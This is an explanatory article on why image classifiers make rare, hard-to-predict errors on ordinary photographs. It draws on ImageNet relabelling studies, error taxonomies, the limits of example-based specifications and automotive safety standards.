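# Why rare misclassifications in image recognition resist prediction

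## What counts as a failure on an ordinary input

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "tape player" or "bagel". People use classifiers to sort photographs, read road signs and screen medical scans. The best ones label the great majority of images correctly but still get a few badly wrong, including photographs that almost anyone could identify at a glance. Engineers can estimate how many such errors to expect, but they usually cannot predict which images will cause them. The reasons lie in how classifiers work and how engineers test them.

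### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a common format in which each point of the grid, called a pixel, holds a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image in this format has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a calculation that turns these numbers into one score per class.

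The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a small example in which a program must sort a 2×2-pixel greyscale image into cat, chicken or dog. The program computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the four pixel values plus a constant, so the whole classifier consists of 12 weights and 3 constants. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between layers. They have millions or even billions of weights, but they also end in one score per class.

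A score can be any number, including a negative one. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by their total, so that the results add up to 1. In symbols, with o for the scores and p for the probabilities:

p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, chicken and dog into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program answers "cat". The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the answer. The probabilities look like degrees of certainty and can mislead. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, explains that training only pushes up the probability of the labelled class, so answers with a probability of 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten.

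Engineers start from random weights and adjust them using images that people have already labelled. For each image, the program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled class. The loss for the image above is 0.41 if the label is "cat" and 2.41 if it is "dog". The program then uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to make the loss smaller. The slope of the loss with respect to each class's score is the probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the labelled class. With the label "dog", training therefore pushes the dog score up with a strength of 0.91 and pushes the cat and chicken scores down with strengths of 0.67 and 0.24. The program repeats this over small batches of images, usually for many passes through the whole collection. Nobody writes down what makes a dog a dog, so the labelled examples serve as the specification.

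### Test images and the same-source assumption

A good fit to the training images is weak evidence that a program will classify new ones correctly. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* gives the extreme case of a look-up table that stores every training image with its label and returns a default answer for everything else. Its training loss is as low as possible, but it is useless on new images. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled images, called the test set, and measure accuracy as the share of these images on which the program's answer matches the recorded label. They often split their images into three parts, one for fitting the weights, one for choosing settings such as the length of training, and one for the final measurement.

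The test works because the weights are fixed before it begins and do not depend on the test images. Measuring the error rate is then an ordinary problem of estimating an average from a random sample, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes. That average is the error rate on an endless stream of further images from the same source. No one can calculate it exactly, but a large random sample gives a close estimate.

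All of this depends on the images coming "from the same source", meaning that training, test and future images are all independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two ways this assumption can fail. If the images depend on one another, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the theory guarantees, or never. If new images come from a different distribution, the measured error estimates the wrong quantity. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* gives the example of a collection of car photographs from Italy, which may work well in Rome or Milan but badly in Tokyo.

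Reusing a test set also causes problems, because a model designed with earlier test scores in mind is no longer independent of the test images. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

### ImageNet

Most of what researchers know about classifier errors comes from one collection of photographs, ImageNet, and the yearly competition based on it, which began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition's version, which has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog. Since 2012 it has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers found candidate photographs by entering class names into image search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on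 whether each photograph showed the class. They keep the test labels secret, so researchers commonly use the validation images as the test set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, under a rule that accepted the right label anywhere among a program's five best guesses. When only the best guess counts, EVA-02 is about 91% accurate, the highest score in a recent comparison by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found a wrong label on about 12% of them and more than one valid label on a third. On the 28,685 images that show a single class and whose original label the annotators confirmed, EVA-02 is right 96.91% of the time, which leaves about 886 errors.

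ImageNet only roughly meets the same-source assumption. Its training images came from an existing collection, and the organisers gathered the validation and test images separately, by the same method. In 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reported that the accuracy of a wide range of classifiers dropped by 11% to 14% on a new test set that researchers had built by following that method again. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the images as well as the classifier, and it can change substantially even when new images are carefully collected in the same way.

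### Four kinds of failure

Someone may have altered the image to cause the error. Typically, the attacker searches for a pattern of very small pixel changes that makes the program give a wrong answer, but others have printed pictures or made solid objects that do the same. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Because someone found each one by searching for an error, they are good evidence about the worst case but not about images that nobody has tampered with.

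Other failures occur outside the circumstances in which the system is meant to work, which engineers call its operating conditions or operational design domain. The Italian car classifier in Tokyo is one case. Another is an image of something that is not on the classifier's list of labels, so any label it gives is wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as verdigris. A standard classifier still labeled them with high confidence.

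An answer marked wrong is weak evidence against a classifier if informed people disagree about the image or need to do research to settle what it shows. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined every apparent error that a large Google model made on 20,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. One photograph of an unbaked bagel was labelled "dough". The model answered "bagel", and the reviewers doubted that this should count as a mistake. On another image, the model answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being a taxi. The reviewers accepted the answer only after they recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city and looked up what its taxis look like.

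Other errors are plain mistakes. The same panel reviewed a photograph of dough in pieces shaped a little like those of a jigsaw, which the model had labelled "jigsaw puzzle". The reviewers classed this as a major mistake, meaning one that a person who understands the classes would find obviously wrong. Nobody had tampered with the photograph, "dough" is on the list of classes, and the image came from the same collection as all the others. This makes it an in-specification input, which is an image of the kind the system was built to handle, with a correct label that informed people would agree on. Errors on such inputs most need explaining, because the usual reasons for failure don't apply.

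*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) suggests that better labels would shrink this last group but not eliminate it. Guo took the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong and compared their labels with the new ones from Volkov and colleagues. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these images. Of those, 61% had a wrong original label, but 204 had a correct label and showed a single class. Some of the 204 may be hard for people as well. The figure also leaves out images that only some of the classifiers got wrong, so it is not a count of any single classifier's real errors.

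The groups are not completely distinct. Besides their images of things outside the list, Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 7,500 unaltered photographs of things on it, keeping only those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 images and kept 80, though they could have kept hundreds more. ResNet-50 labeled one photograph of a candle a jack-o'-lantern with a probability of 99.94%, although no pumpkin or carved face is visible. Many of these photographs are individually ordinary and have a clear answer, but the collection as a whole is far from typical. Another classifier, DenseNet-121, gets about 2% of them right, while ordinary classifiers usually exceed 90% on the standard ImageNet images of the same classes. Because the photographs were selected for being misclassified, the collection proves that such failures exist but cannot show how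 common they are.

### What an accuracy figure leaves open

Suppose a classifier is right on 99.9% of in-specification images, far better than EVA-02 does on the cleanest part of ImageNet. If a company runs it on a million such photographs, it will get about 1,000 wrong. Accuracy is the fraction of images it gets right, so knowing the accuracy doesn't reveal which images it gets wrong.

This hardly matters on a test set, because the engineers have the labels and can list the errors, which would number about 50 in 50,000 images. The company's million photographs have no labels, so nothing marks the 1,000 errors among the 999,000 correct answers. A low softmax probability can't be expected to identify all of them, as the candle example shows with its probability of 99.94%.

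Two classifiers with the same accuracy may have no errors in common, and the errors of real models can overlap surprisingly little. Vasudevan and colleagues compared their first model with a stronger one, counting an answer as correct if it named any class truly present in the image. Accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 98.1%, but the stronger model corrected 209 of the first model's errors and made 170 on images that the first had got right. These counts predate the panel's review of the stronger model's new answers, which found nearly half of them to be correct or impossible to judge fairly. Even so, knowing the first model's errors would have been little help in predicting the second's.

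We can ask three separate questions about any classifier: how often it fails, on which images, and why. The failure rate is an average, so we can estimate it from a random sample of labelled images, within a margin of error, without understanding any individual mistake.

A classifier's past errors are not a reliable guide to which unlabelled images it will get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, across frames of an alligator swimming, the predicted class jumped erratically between unrelated classes from one frame to the next. Knowing the result on one frame is therefore not much help in predicting the result on the next, even when the two are nearly identical.

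Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, presumably because each pair often appears together in training photographs. These associations plausibly explain some errors, but an engineer cannot use them to predict which snowy photographs the program will label "shovel". Estimating the rate of such errors would also require knowing how often snow appears and how often the program goes wrong when it does.

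A complete list of the errors in a batch of images would give the failure rate, but not the causes. Guo's list of 204 images is exact, for example, but nothing in it explains why 66 classifiers misclassified every one.

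## How labelled examples stand in for a specification

For most software, engineers can write a rule for correct behaviour, called a specification, and check the program against it. For an image classifier, they use labelled images instead, which leave much of the correct behaviour undefined.

### Checkable specifications

Consider a program that sorts a list of numbers. Its precondition describes the inputs it must handle, here any finite list of numbers. Its postcondition describes a correct result, which must contain the same numbers in ascending order. Anyone can check an output against this without knowing how the program works, and for a short program a mathematician can often prove that every output will pass. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the general form, which looks like this with F for the program and I for an input:

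for all I: pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I))

A specification requires that whenever an input satisfies the precondition, the input and output together satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each valid input, while a partial one may allow several. For example, "the output must be as long as the input" is a partial specification of sorting. It covers infinitely many lists, but a program that returned every list unchanged would satisfy it.

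Now suppose the program must detect whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. The precondition is easy, since any image of the right size will do, but the postcondition requires a definition of a pedestrian. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried dictionary definitions in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" solves that problem, but the dictionary defines a person as a "human", which is no easier to find in an image. None of these definitions describes what to look for in terms of pixel values.

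Salay and Czarnecki tried to define a pedestrian more formally. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected in the usual way and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it misses a person who is sitting in a wheelchair or whose head is behind a parked van. It is easy to write in formal logic, but a program that applies it has to find legs and heads in the image, and these are as hard to define as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest replacing the words with a wire-frame model of the body that a program can fit to an image, though existing models of this kind still learn partly from examples.

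Developers therefore let the examples define the task, which makes the labelled images an example-set specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes such a training set as "necessarily incomplete". It covers only the images in it, whereas the rule for sorting covers every possible list. These images may not represent the rest, and even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations, because these are often rare. The researchers also consider it possible that no one can ever fully specify human categories such as "pedestrian", in which case engineers may have no alternative to learning from examples.

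ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of car electronics, assumes that engineers can specify each component completely. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the checking methods it recommends, giving more weight to those it recommends strongly. They found that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods apply, even if people can understand how the program works. If there is a specification but people can't understand how the program works, 97% of the testing methods apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

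### What partial specifications add

Engineers can still write down some of what they know. Salay and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, and the 2018 report lowered the limit to 8 feet. This is a necessary condition, so a system can use it to reject a detection that is too tall. When the classifier is unsure, the car can also use the rule as a cautious fallback and treat every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian, including dogs and postboxes. Applying even this rule takes more than a classifier, because a single photograph doesn't reveal an object's height unless the system also knows how far away the object is.

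Other partial specifications list changes to an image that should not affect the answer. Moving the picture one pixel to the right, for example, should not change the answer from "pedestrian" to something else. Engineers call such a constraint an invariant, and they can test it without labels by comparing the answers before and after the change. Both kinds of constraint cover far more images than any training set. They are also weak, because a program that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would satisfy both the height limit and the invariant.

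In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a requirement that a machine can check. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the classifier's either. To find out how much change people tolerate, they showed photographs to about 2,000 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether they saw a car. Some photographs were unaltered, and the others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or a different brightness.

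Hu and colleagues measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, towards 1, using a standard formula for perceived image quality. They then looked for the point at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, people's accuracy fell at 0.84, so a classifier must be at least as accurate on images with up to that much frost as on the originals. A second requirement, for consistency, needs no labels: with frost up to 0.91, the classifier must keep its original answer at least as often as it does with the mildest frost.

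Real classifiers can fail these tests. Hu and colleagues estimated that adding random noise to photographs lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points, but ResNet-50 still failed because passing requires 95% confidence that accuracy does not drop at all.

The requirement compares accuracy after a change with accuracy before it, so a classifier that is often wrong on the unaltered images can pass if it does no worse on the altered ones. In the paper's worked example, ResNet-50 passes with 33% accuracy on both the original and the altered photographs. Because the requirement concerns averages, a classifier can also pass when a change turns some right answers into wrong ones, provided the change corrects enough others. The limits hold only for one task and one kind of image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the accuracy limit for frost is 0.61 instead of 0.84.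 The test still relies on ImageNet's labels to identify which photographs show cars.

### Many rules fit the same examples

A finite set of examples cannot single out one rule. The program that sorts 2×2-pixel greyscale images into cat, chicken and dog has 256⁴, or about 4.29 billion, possible inputs, because each pixel can take 256 values. If people label a million of these images, each remaining one could be a cat, a chicken or a dog without contradicting any example, so the number of rules that fit the examples perfectly is 3 to the power of about 4.29 billion. Nearly all of these rules are absurd, but the examples alone don't exclude them. Which rule the network learns also depends on its design and training method, and training runs that fit the examples equally well can still produce models that disagree about new images.

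The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about scientific evidence with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. The date in its definition is not enough reason to reject "grue", because someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". People prefer "green" for reasons that do not come from the emeralds examined so far. Likewise, if every shovel in a training set is standing in snow, nobody can tell from the photographs whether the label refers to the shovel or to the shovel and snow together.

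### Three meanings of "in specification"

Without a written rule, people can mean different things when they call an image "in specification". They may mean that it comes from the same source as the labelled examples, as test-set estimates require. But this depends on how someone obtained the image, so no one can establish it just by looking.

They may instead mean that the image falls within the stated operating conditions, such as dry roads in daylight, or that informed people would agree on its label. An image can pass any of these tests and fail another.

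Volkov and colleagues describe an ImageNet photograph of a face striped with a white, creamy substance. The festival-like background suggests body paint, but the substance could also be sunscreen, so people can only make an educated guess at the label. Yet the photograph comes from the same source as the rest of the collection, and if a company had promised that its classifier would handle ordinary photographs of people, the promise would cover this one too.

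A clear photograph of a mobile phone released this year is the opposite case. Everyone would agree on the label, and the photograph would meet most reasonable operating conditions, but it does not come from the same source as ImageNet's pictures, which date from 2012. ImageNet's accuracy figures include the face, which is outside the specification, but we can learn little from them about new phones, which are within it.

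### Rewriting ImageNet's definitions

If labelled examples are the specification, a wrong label is a mistake in the specification. ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues' relabelled validation set, is a good test of how much people must decide before they can correct such mistakes.

Seven annotators worked on the project, none of them an expert in the species and objects they had to identify. The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that nobody had to keep every possible label in mind. Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its photographs, consulted reference sites and wrote a working definition in a shared table. The annotator then drew a box around each relevant object and labelled it, and could use suggestions from two computer models. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images and compared the results.

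ImageNet's class names often didn't fit their photographs, so the new team started from the photographs, whereas the original workers had started from the names. The class "ear, spike" officially refers to ears of grain, but most of its pictures show corn. "Tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. When a name and its photographs disagreed, the team preferred to change the name and keep the photographs, in effect giving the examples priority over the written definition.

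Volkov and colleagues had expected to settle the rules in advance, using earlier research on ImageNet's faults, but they kept having to revise the definitions as new questions came up during the work. One recurring question was "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?" Another was whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team dealt with these by adding tags. A toy or drawing that looks like a member of a class now gets the label of that class and the tag "rendition". Banning renditions would have emptied some classes, such as triceratops, because no photographs of the living animal exist.

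The team also changed the rule for which objects to label. At first, annotators had to mark every visible object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They began finding objects only a few dozen pixels across, which they could recognise only by zooming in and using the context, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The later rule covers only objects that stand out at first sight.

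Some labels required information from outside the picture. One snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a species that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. The team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder".

About 12% of the images have wrong original labels. Of these, 1,886 (3.8% of all images) show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, 2,763 show a single class other than the recorded one, and 1,387 show several classes but not the recorded one.

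The results depend partly on the rules the team chose. Volkov and colleagues found several valid labels on 33.3% of the images, compared with 11% to 21.6% in earlier relabelling projects. They attribute the difference to their original policy of marking everything. The annotators also shared a European background, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. A second round of checking is still under way, but the team expects only minor changes.

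The new labels change the measured accuracy of some models much more than others. The table gives the accuracy of five models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid class. Under the new labels, an answer counts as correct if it matches any valid label. The last column covers only the 4,150 of these images whose original label was wrong.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was wrong |
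|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 72.54% | 77.64% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | General-purpose | 70.95% | 77.04% | 45.2% |
| SigLIP2 | Matches images to text | 85.82% | 88.43% | 40.8% |
| EffNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 34.8% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 33.6% |

GPT-5.4 gains about five percentage points, while EVA-02 gains almost nothing. One likely reason is that EVA-02 had learned patterns in ImageNet's labels, including some of the mistakes. In the published figures, EVA-02's answer matches the original label on about 43,940 images, but it gives a valid answer on only about 42,570 of the images whose original label was valid. It must therefore have given the same wrong label as the original workers on at least about 1,370 other images, and those answers count as correct when the labelled examples serve as the specification.

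EVA-02 may not have learned every one of those mistakes from its training images, since anyone might confuse two similar snakes and some of the new labels may be wrong. Still, GPT-5.4 does better than EVA-02 on the images with wrong original labels, despite being almost 14 points behind overall, as we would expect if EVA-02 had learned conventions that GPT-5.4 had not. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-5.4, because in the second round the annotators see suggestions from models of the same general type.

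The decision about toys also affects the scores. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested did worse on single-class images tagged as renditions than on single-class images in general. EVA-02 scored 87.3% on the renditions, compared with 91.5% in general. If the team had decided that a toy gun is not a gun, some of the errors on renditions would have become correct rejections or disappeared from the test.

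### What safety standards require

Car makers have to write safety requirements for classifiers even though no one can fully define a pedestrian. The standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise someone. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal. It also requires validation targets, which are values engineers can use to argue that the system meets the criterion.

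"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for this purpose. Burton says that engineers must also define what characterises a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one and how much of the body may be hidden. They must decide how many wrong answers in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. They can then write the requirement as a contract, with A for the assumptions about the input, G for the guarantee and M for the system:

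for all i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

This has the same form as a precondition and postcondition. However, no one can prove it for every image that a car's camera might record, so engineers settle for a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance criterion

Like an accuracy figure, the criterion covers how often the system fails but not which inputs it fails on, so a system can fully meet it and still make errors that nobody can foresee.

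The probability also depends on how often each situation occurs in use, which Burton says no one can fully know for something as complex as automated driving. Delseny and colleagues likewise say that we cannot demonstrate that a sample of images is representative if we don't know how the whole population is distributed.

More recent guidance pays closer attention to data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses mainly on machine learning. One part deals with refining the definition of the inputs that a system must handle. Another sets out a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and written requirements through design, construction and checking to maintenance. This treats a dataset much as older standards treat software. Delseny and colleagues had similarly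 argued in 2021 that training data is part of the specification, so it should meet the same demands for correctness, completeness and consistency. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also accept that engineers cannot fully specify how a learned component will behave. They want the component's contract to state the conditions it relies on and how uncertain its answers are. A pedestrian detector, for instance, should supply the evidence for its answer and report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. This would help the rest of the car respond cautiously, but only to problems that the detector or a monitor identifies.

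### Deriving operating conditions from data

All these contracts depend on a description of the operating conditions. Experts usually write it early in a project, as a list of measurable quantities with permitted ranges. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that the ranges are often easy to specify, but how the quantities depend on one another is much harder. For example, a safe landing speed varies with weather and visibility, and experts can hardly list every combination beforehand.

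Christensen and colleagues propose working the conditions out from recorded data instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as speed and altitude. Around every point known to belong to the operating conditions, their method places a smooth hump, which has a height of 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new set of conditions x combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the humps there:

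α(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two humps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at x and the rest are negligible, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The system counts x as inside the operating conditions if the score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using valid records that they kept out of the construction, based on the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If a record known to be outside those conditions scores too high, the program narrows the hump that contributes most and repeats this until the score is low enough. The same data always gives the same result, whatever order the records come in, which is useful to anyone who has to certify the system.

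Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a real aviation problem. It can capture combinations of conditions that an expert might miss, but it excludes acceptable situations if nobody has recorded anything close to them. The method also ignores how often each situation occurs, so it cannot provide the distribution that Burton's probability requires.

The method has a more basic limitation for image classifiers, because it works with measured quantities and not with the content of pictures. Two photographs taken at the same speed, altitude and time of day can show different objects. Even a perfect description of the operating conditions in these terms would not distinguish an ordinary photograph of dough from the one that a classifier labelled "jigsaw puzzle".

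## Which recorded errors are real, and what they look like

A test program records an error whenever a classifier's answer differs from the image's label, even if the label is wrong. The recorded errors therefore include both real mistakes and faulty labels, and researchers have to separate them before they can ask why a classifier fails.

Faulty ImageNet labels take several forms. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives the example of a digital watch labeled "stopwatch". Other photographs show several objects but have a label for only one, so if a photograph of a tent and a shovel is labeled "shovel", a classifier that answers "tent" is marked wrong. ImageNet also has classes that overlap almost completely, including two both called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. Researchers often allow for images with several objects by measuring multi-label accuracy, which gives credit for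 any class present in the image.

### From 676 apparent errors to 378

In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues formed a panel that worked with 20,000 validation images. Earlier researchers had recorded every valid label they could find for these images. The first model the panel reviewed matched ImageNet's original labels 89.5% of the time and made 676 apparent errors when judged against the fuller set of labels.

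On 221 of these images, the model had given an answer that no model in the earlier project had given, so nobody had judged it. All five reviewers examined each of the 221. They could see the model's answer, its probability and the labels that earlier reviewers had accepted or rejected, and they could browse the other validation images of a class to see where its boundaries lay. If they disagreed, those in the minority argued their case before a final vote. Sometimes one reviewer had noticed evidence that the other four had missed. The first round removed 140 errors and left 536.

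In a second round, the reviewers rechecked all the remaining images and overturned some of the earlier project's decisions. This left 378 errors. The other 298, or 44% of the original list, were correct predictions, unclear cases or faulty labels. For example, the model had predicted "cassette" for a photograph labelled "tape player" that showed both. It had also predicted "fly" for an insect labelled "bee" that turned out to be a bee-fly, a type of fly. The corrections raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

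The reviewers judged 40.7% of the 378 errors to be major, such as labelling a photograph of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The rest were minor, such as calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, another breed of large white dog. On a sample of 1,000 images, the same model scored 97.8% and the best human labeller 97.4%. A model can therefore beat a careful person on average and still make mistakes that the person would not. Much of the model's advantage came from plants and animals. On objects, the person scored 99.0% and the model 98.1%.

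The proportions were similar on ImageNet-V2, the 2019 repeat of ImageNet's test set. Vasudevan and colleagues sampled 100 of the model's apparent errors there and dismissed 47. They judged 41.5% of the other 53 to be major.

The figure of 378 may still be too low. The panel looked only at images on which the model disagreed with the accepted labels, so it never saw those on which the model repeated a wrong label. Such cases are probably common, since EVA-02 shares many wrong labels with ImageNet's original workers. The panel's verdicts are also the opinions of five people who said they were not experts on dogs or other animals.

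### Four categories of mistake

The panel sorted the 378 errors into four categories:

- **Similar classes (64.0%).** The model confuses two closely related classes, such as a wall clock and a sundial. Vasudevan and colleagues call these errors fine-grained.
- **Similar to something off the list (14.3%).** The image contains something that has no ImageNet class, and the model names the nearest class that exists. One photograph labelled "syringe" also shows a chinchilla, which the model called a hamster.
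- **Spurious correlation (13.8%).** The model names something that is absent but often appears in such scenes. It answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer.
- **Unusual example (7.9%).** The object belongs to its class but looks more like a typical member of another one. The model called an odd-looking stove a hamper.

The names of these categories suggest causes, but the reviewers saw only the image, the model's answer and the labels. They also put an error under spurious correlation if the answer resembled nothing in the image, so an error in this category may be unrelated to the background.

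Since most of the errors involved similar classes, Vasudevan and colleagues looked for pairs of classes that the model often confused. They counted 481 confusions, more than the number of images because some images have several valid labels. Most confused pairs occurred only once or twice. The two most frequent, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri (two kinds of lemur), occurred five times each. A thousand classes form 499,500 possible pairs, so past confusions are little help in predicting which pair will come next. Because the confusions were spread over so many pairs, engineers also could not remove many of the errors by collecting better data for a few troublesome classes.

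### ImageNet-M

Vasudevan and colleagues wanted a test on which a good classifier should score 100%. They took the 155 mistakes by the first model that they had judged major and ran three other strong models on the same images. The four models differed in training data and methods. The researchers kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four made a major mistake and called this set ImageNet-M. They also checked that none of the models' answers was valid, and tried to add every other label that a future model might correctly give.

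The first model scores zero on ImageNet-M by construction, and the other three get 9, 19 and 24 of the 68 images right. These low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the images. Most older and much weaker classifiers, going back to AlexNet from 2012, get between 10 and 25 right, because the researchers didn't choose the images based on those classifiers' errors. The best score in the paper is 42, from a version of the CoCa model that its developers had trained further on ImageNet.

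That result is from 2022, so it is a poor guide to current models. Newer classifiers still misclassify more than half of the images in a comparable set from 2026, described below.

### Sorting errors automatically

A panel of five cannot review the errors of hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the sorting and ran it on 962 of them. It puts each apparent error through six checks and stops at the first one that applies:

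1. It accepts an answer that describes an equivalent or broader class. "Tusker" is correct for an African elephant, but "African elephant" may be wrong for a tusker, which could be a boar.
2. It accepts the name of any other labelled object in the image, such as the barn or the fence in a photograph labelled "ox".
3. It checks whether the answer and a valid label belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers had made 161 such groups by asking which classes an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as French horn and cornet.
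4. It looks for something off the list. The program finds the ten training images that look most like the photograph. If any of them belongs to the same group as the answer, a second model compares the photograph with a range of names, including some that are not ImageNet classes. If one of those fits best, the program blames the missing class. In one photograph labelled "coral reef", the classifier had named a fish on ImageNet's list in place of a similar one that isn't.
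5. It checks whether the panel had listed the image as an unusual example.
6. It checks whether the answer often appears in photographs together with something in the image. The researchers had extracted 1,019 such pairs of classes from another set of ImageNet labels. This explains the answer "ski" for a photograph of a ski mask in the Alps.

An error that no check explains is an unexplained failure. The checks run from the mildest explanation to the most serious, so the program assigns each error the mildest category that fits. If a stove resembled a hamper and the two were also in the same group of similar classes, the error would count as a confusion of similar classes.

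Peychev and colleagues tested the program on the 378 errors the panel had categorized. It left 62 unexplained, or about 3 for every 1,000 images in the test. It assigned 73.1% of the other 316 to the same category as the panel did. The researchers reviewed the 85 disagreements and considered the panel's choice clearly better in 32.

| Panel's category | Errors | Same category | Different category | Unexplained |
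|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 242 | 192 | 25 | 25 |
| Similar to something off the list | 54 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Unusual example | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 378 | 231 | 85 | 62 |

The overall agreement depends heavily on the first row. Of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlations, the program put only 7 in that category. It also put 24 errors there that the panel had classified differently. For unusual examples, the program uses the panel's own list, so agreement there is not independent evidence. People and the program can therefore agree fairly well on which errors involve similar classes, but much less well on the causes of the stranger ones.

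The program is more useful for comparing models. As multi-label accuracy rises, unexplained failures fall faster than errors overall, so they make up a smaller share of the errors that remain. For man-made objects, that share falls about three times as steeply once accuracy passes roughly 93%. Among models of the same accuracy, those trained on more images had a smaller share of unexplained failures.

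Part of this trend may come from the method. The program identifies an example as unusual only if one of the panel's two strong models got it wrong. When a weaker classifier fails on another unusual object, the program attributes the error to something else or leaves it unexplained, which makes weak models look worse. The effect is probably small, because the panel put fewer than 8% of the first model's errors in this category.

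The mix of errors also depends on what the image shows. Confusions between similar classes account for up to 88% of errors on plants and animals but at most 50% on man-made objects. Spurious correlations and unexplained failures make up larger shares of the errors on objects. Peychev and colleagues suggest that photographs of objects are often cluttered with other things, many of which have no ImageNet class.

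### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Researchers often look for hard images by keeping the ones that good classifiers get wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen and shows that it also collects mislabelled images. If a photograph of a digital watch is labelled "stopwatch", every classifier that recognises the watch is marked wrong, and a better classifier will fail just as reliably. The screen removes most correctly labelled images because at least one classifier gets them right.

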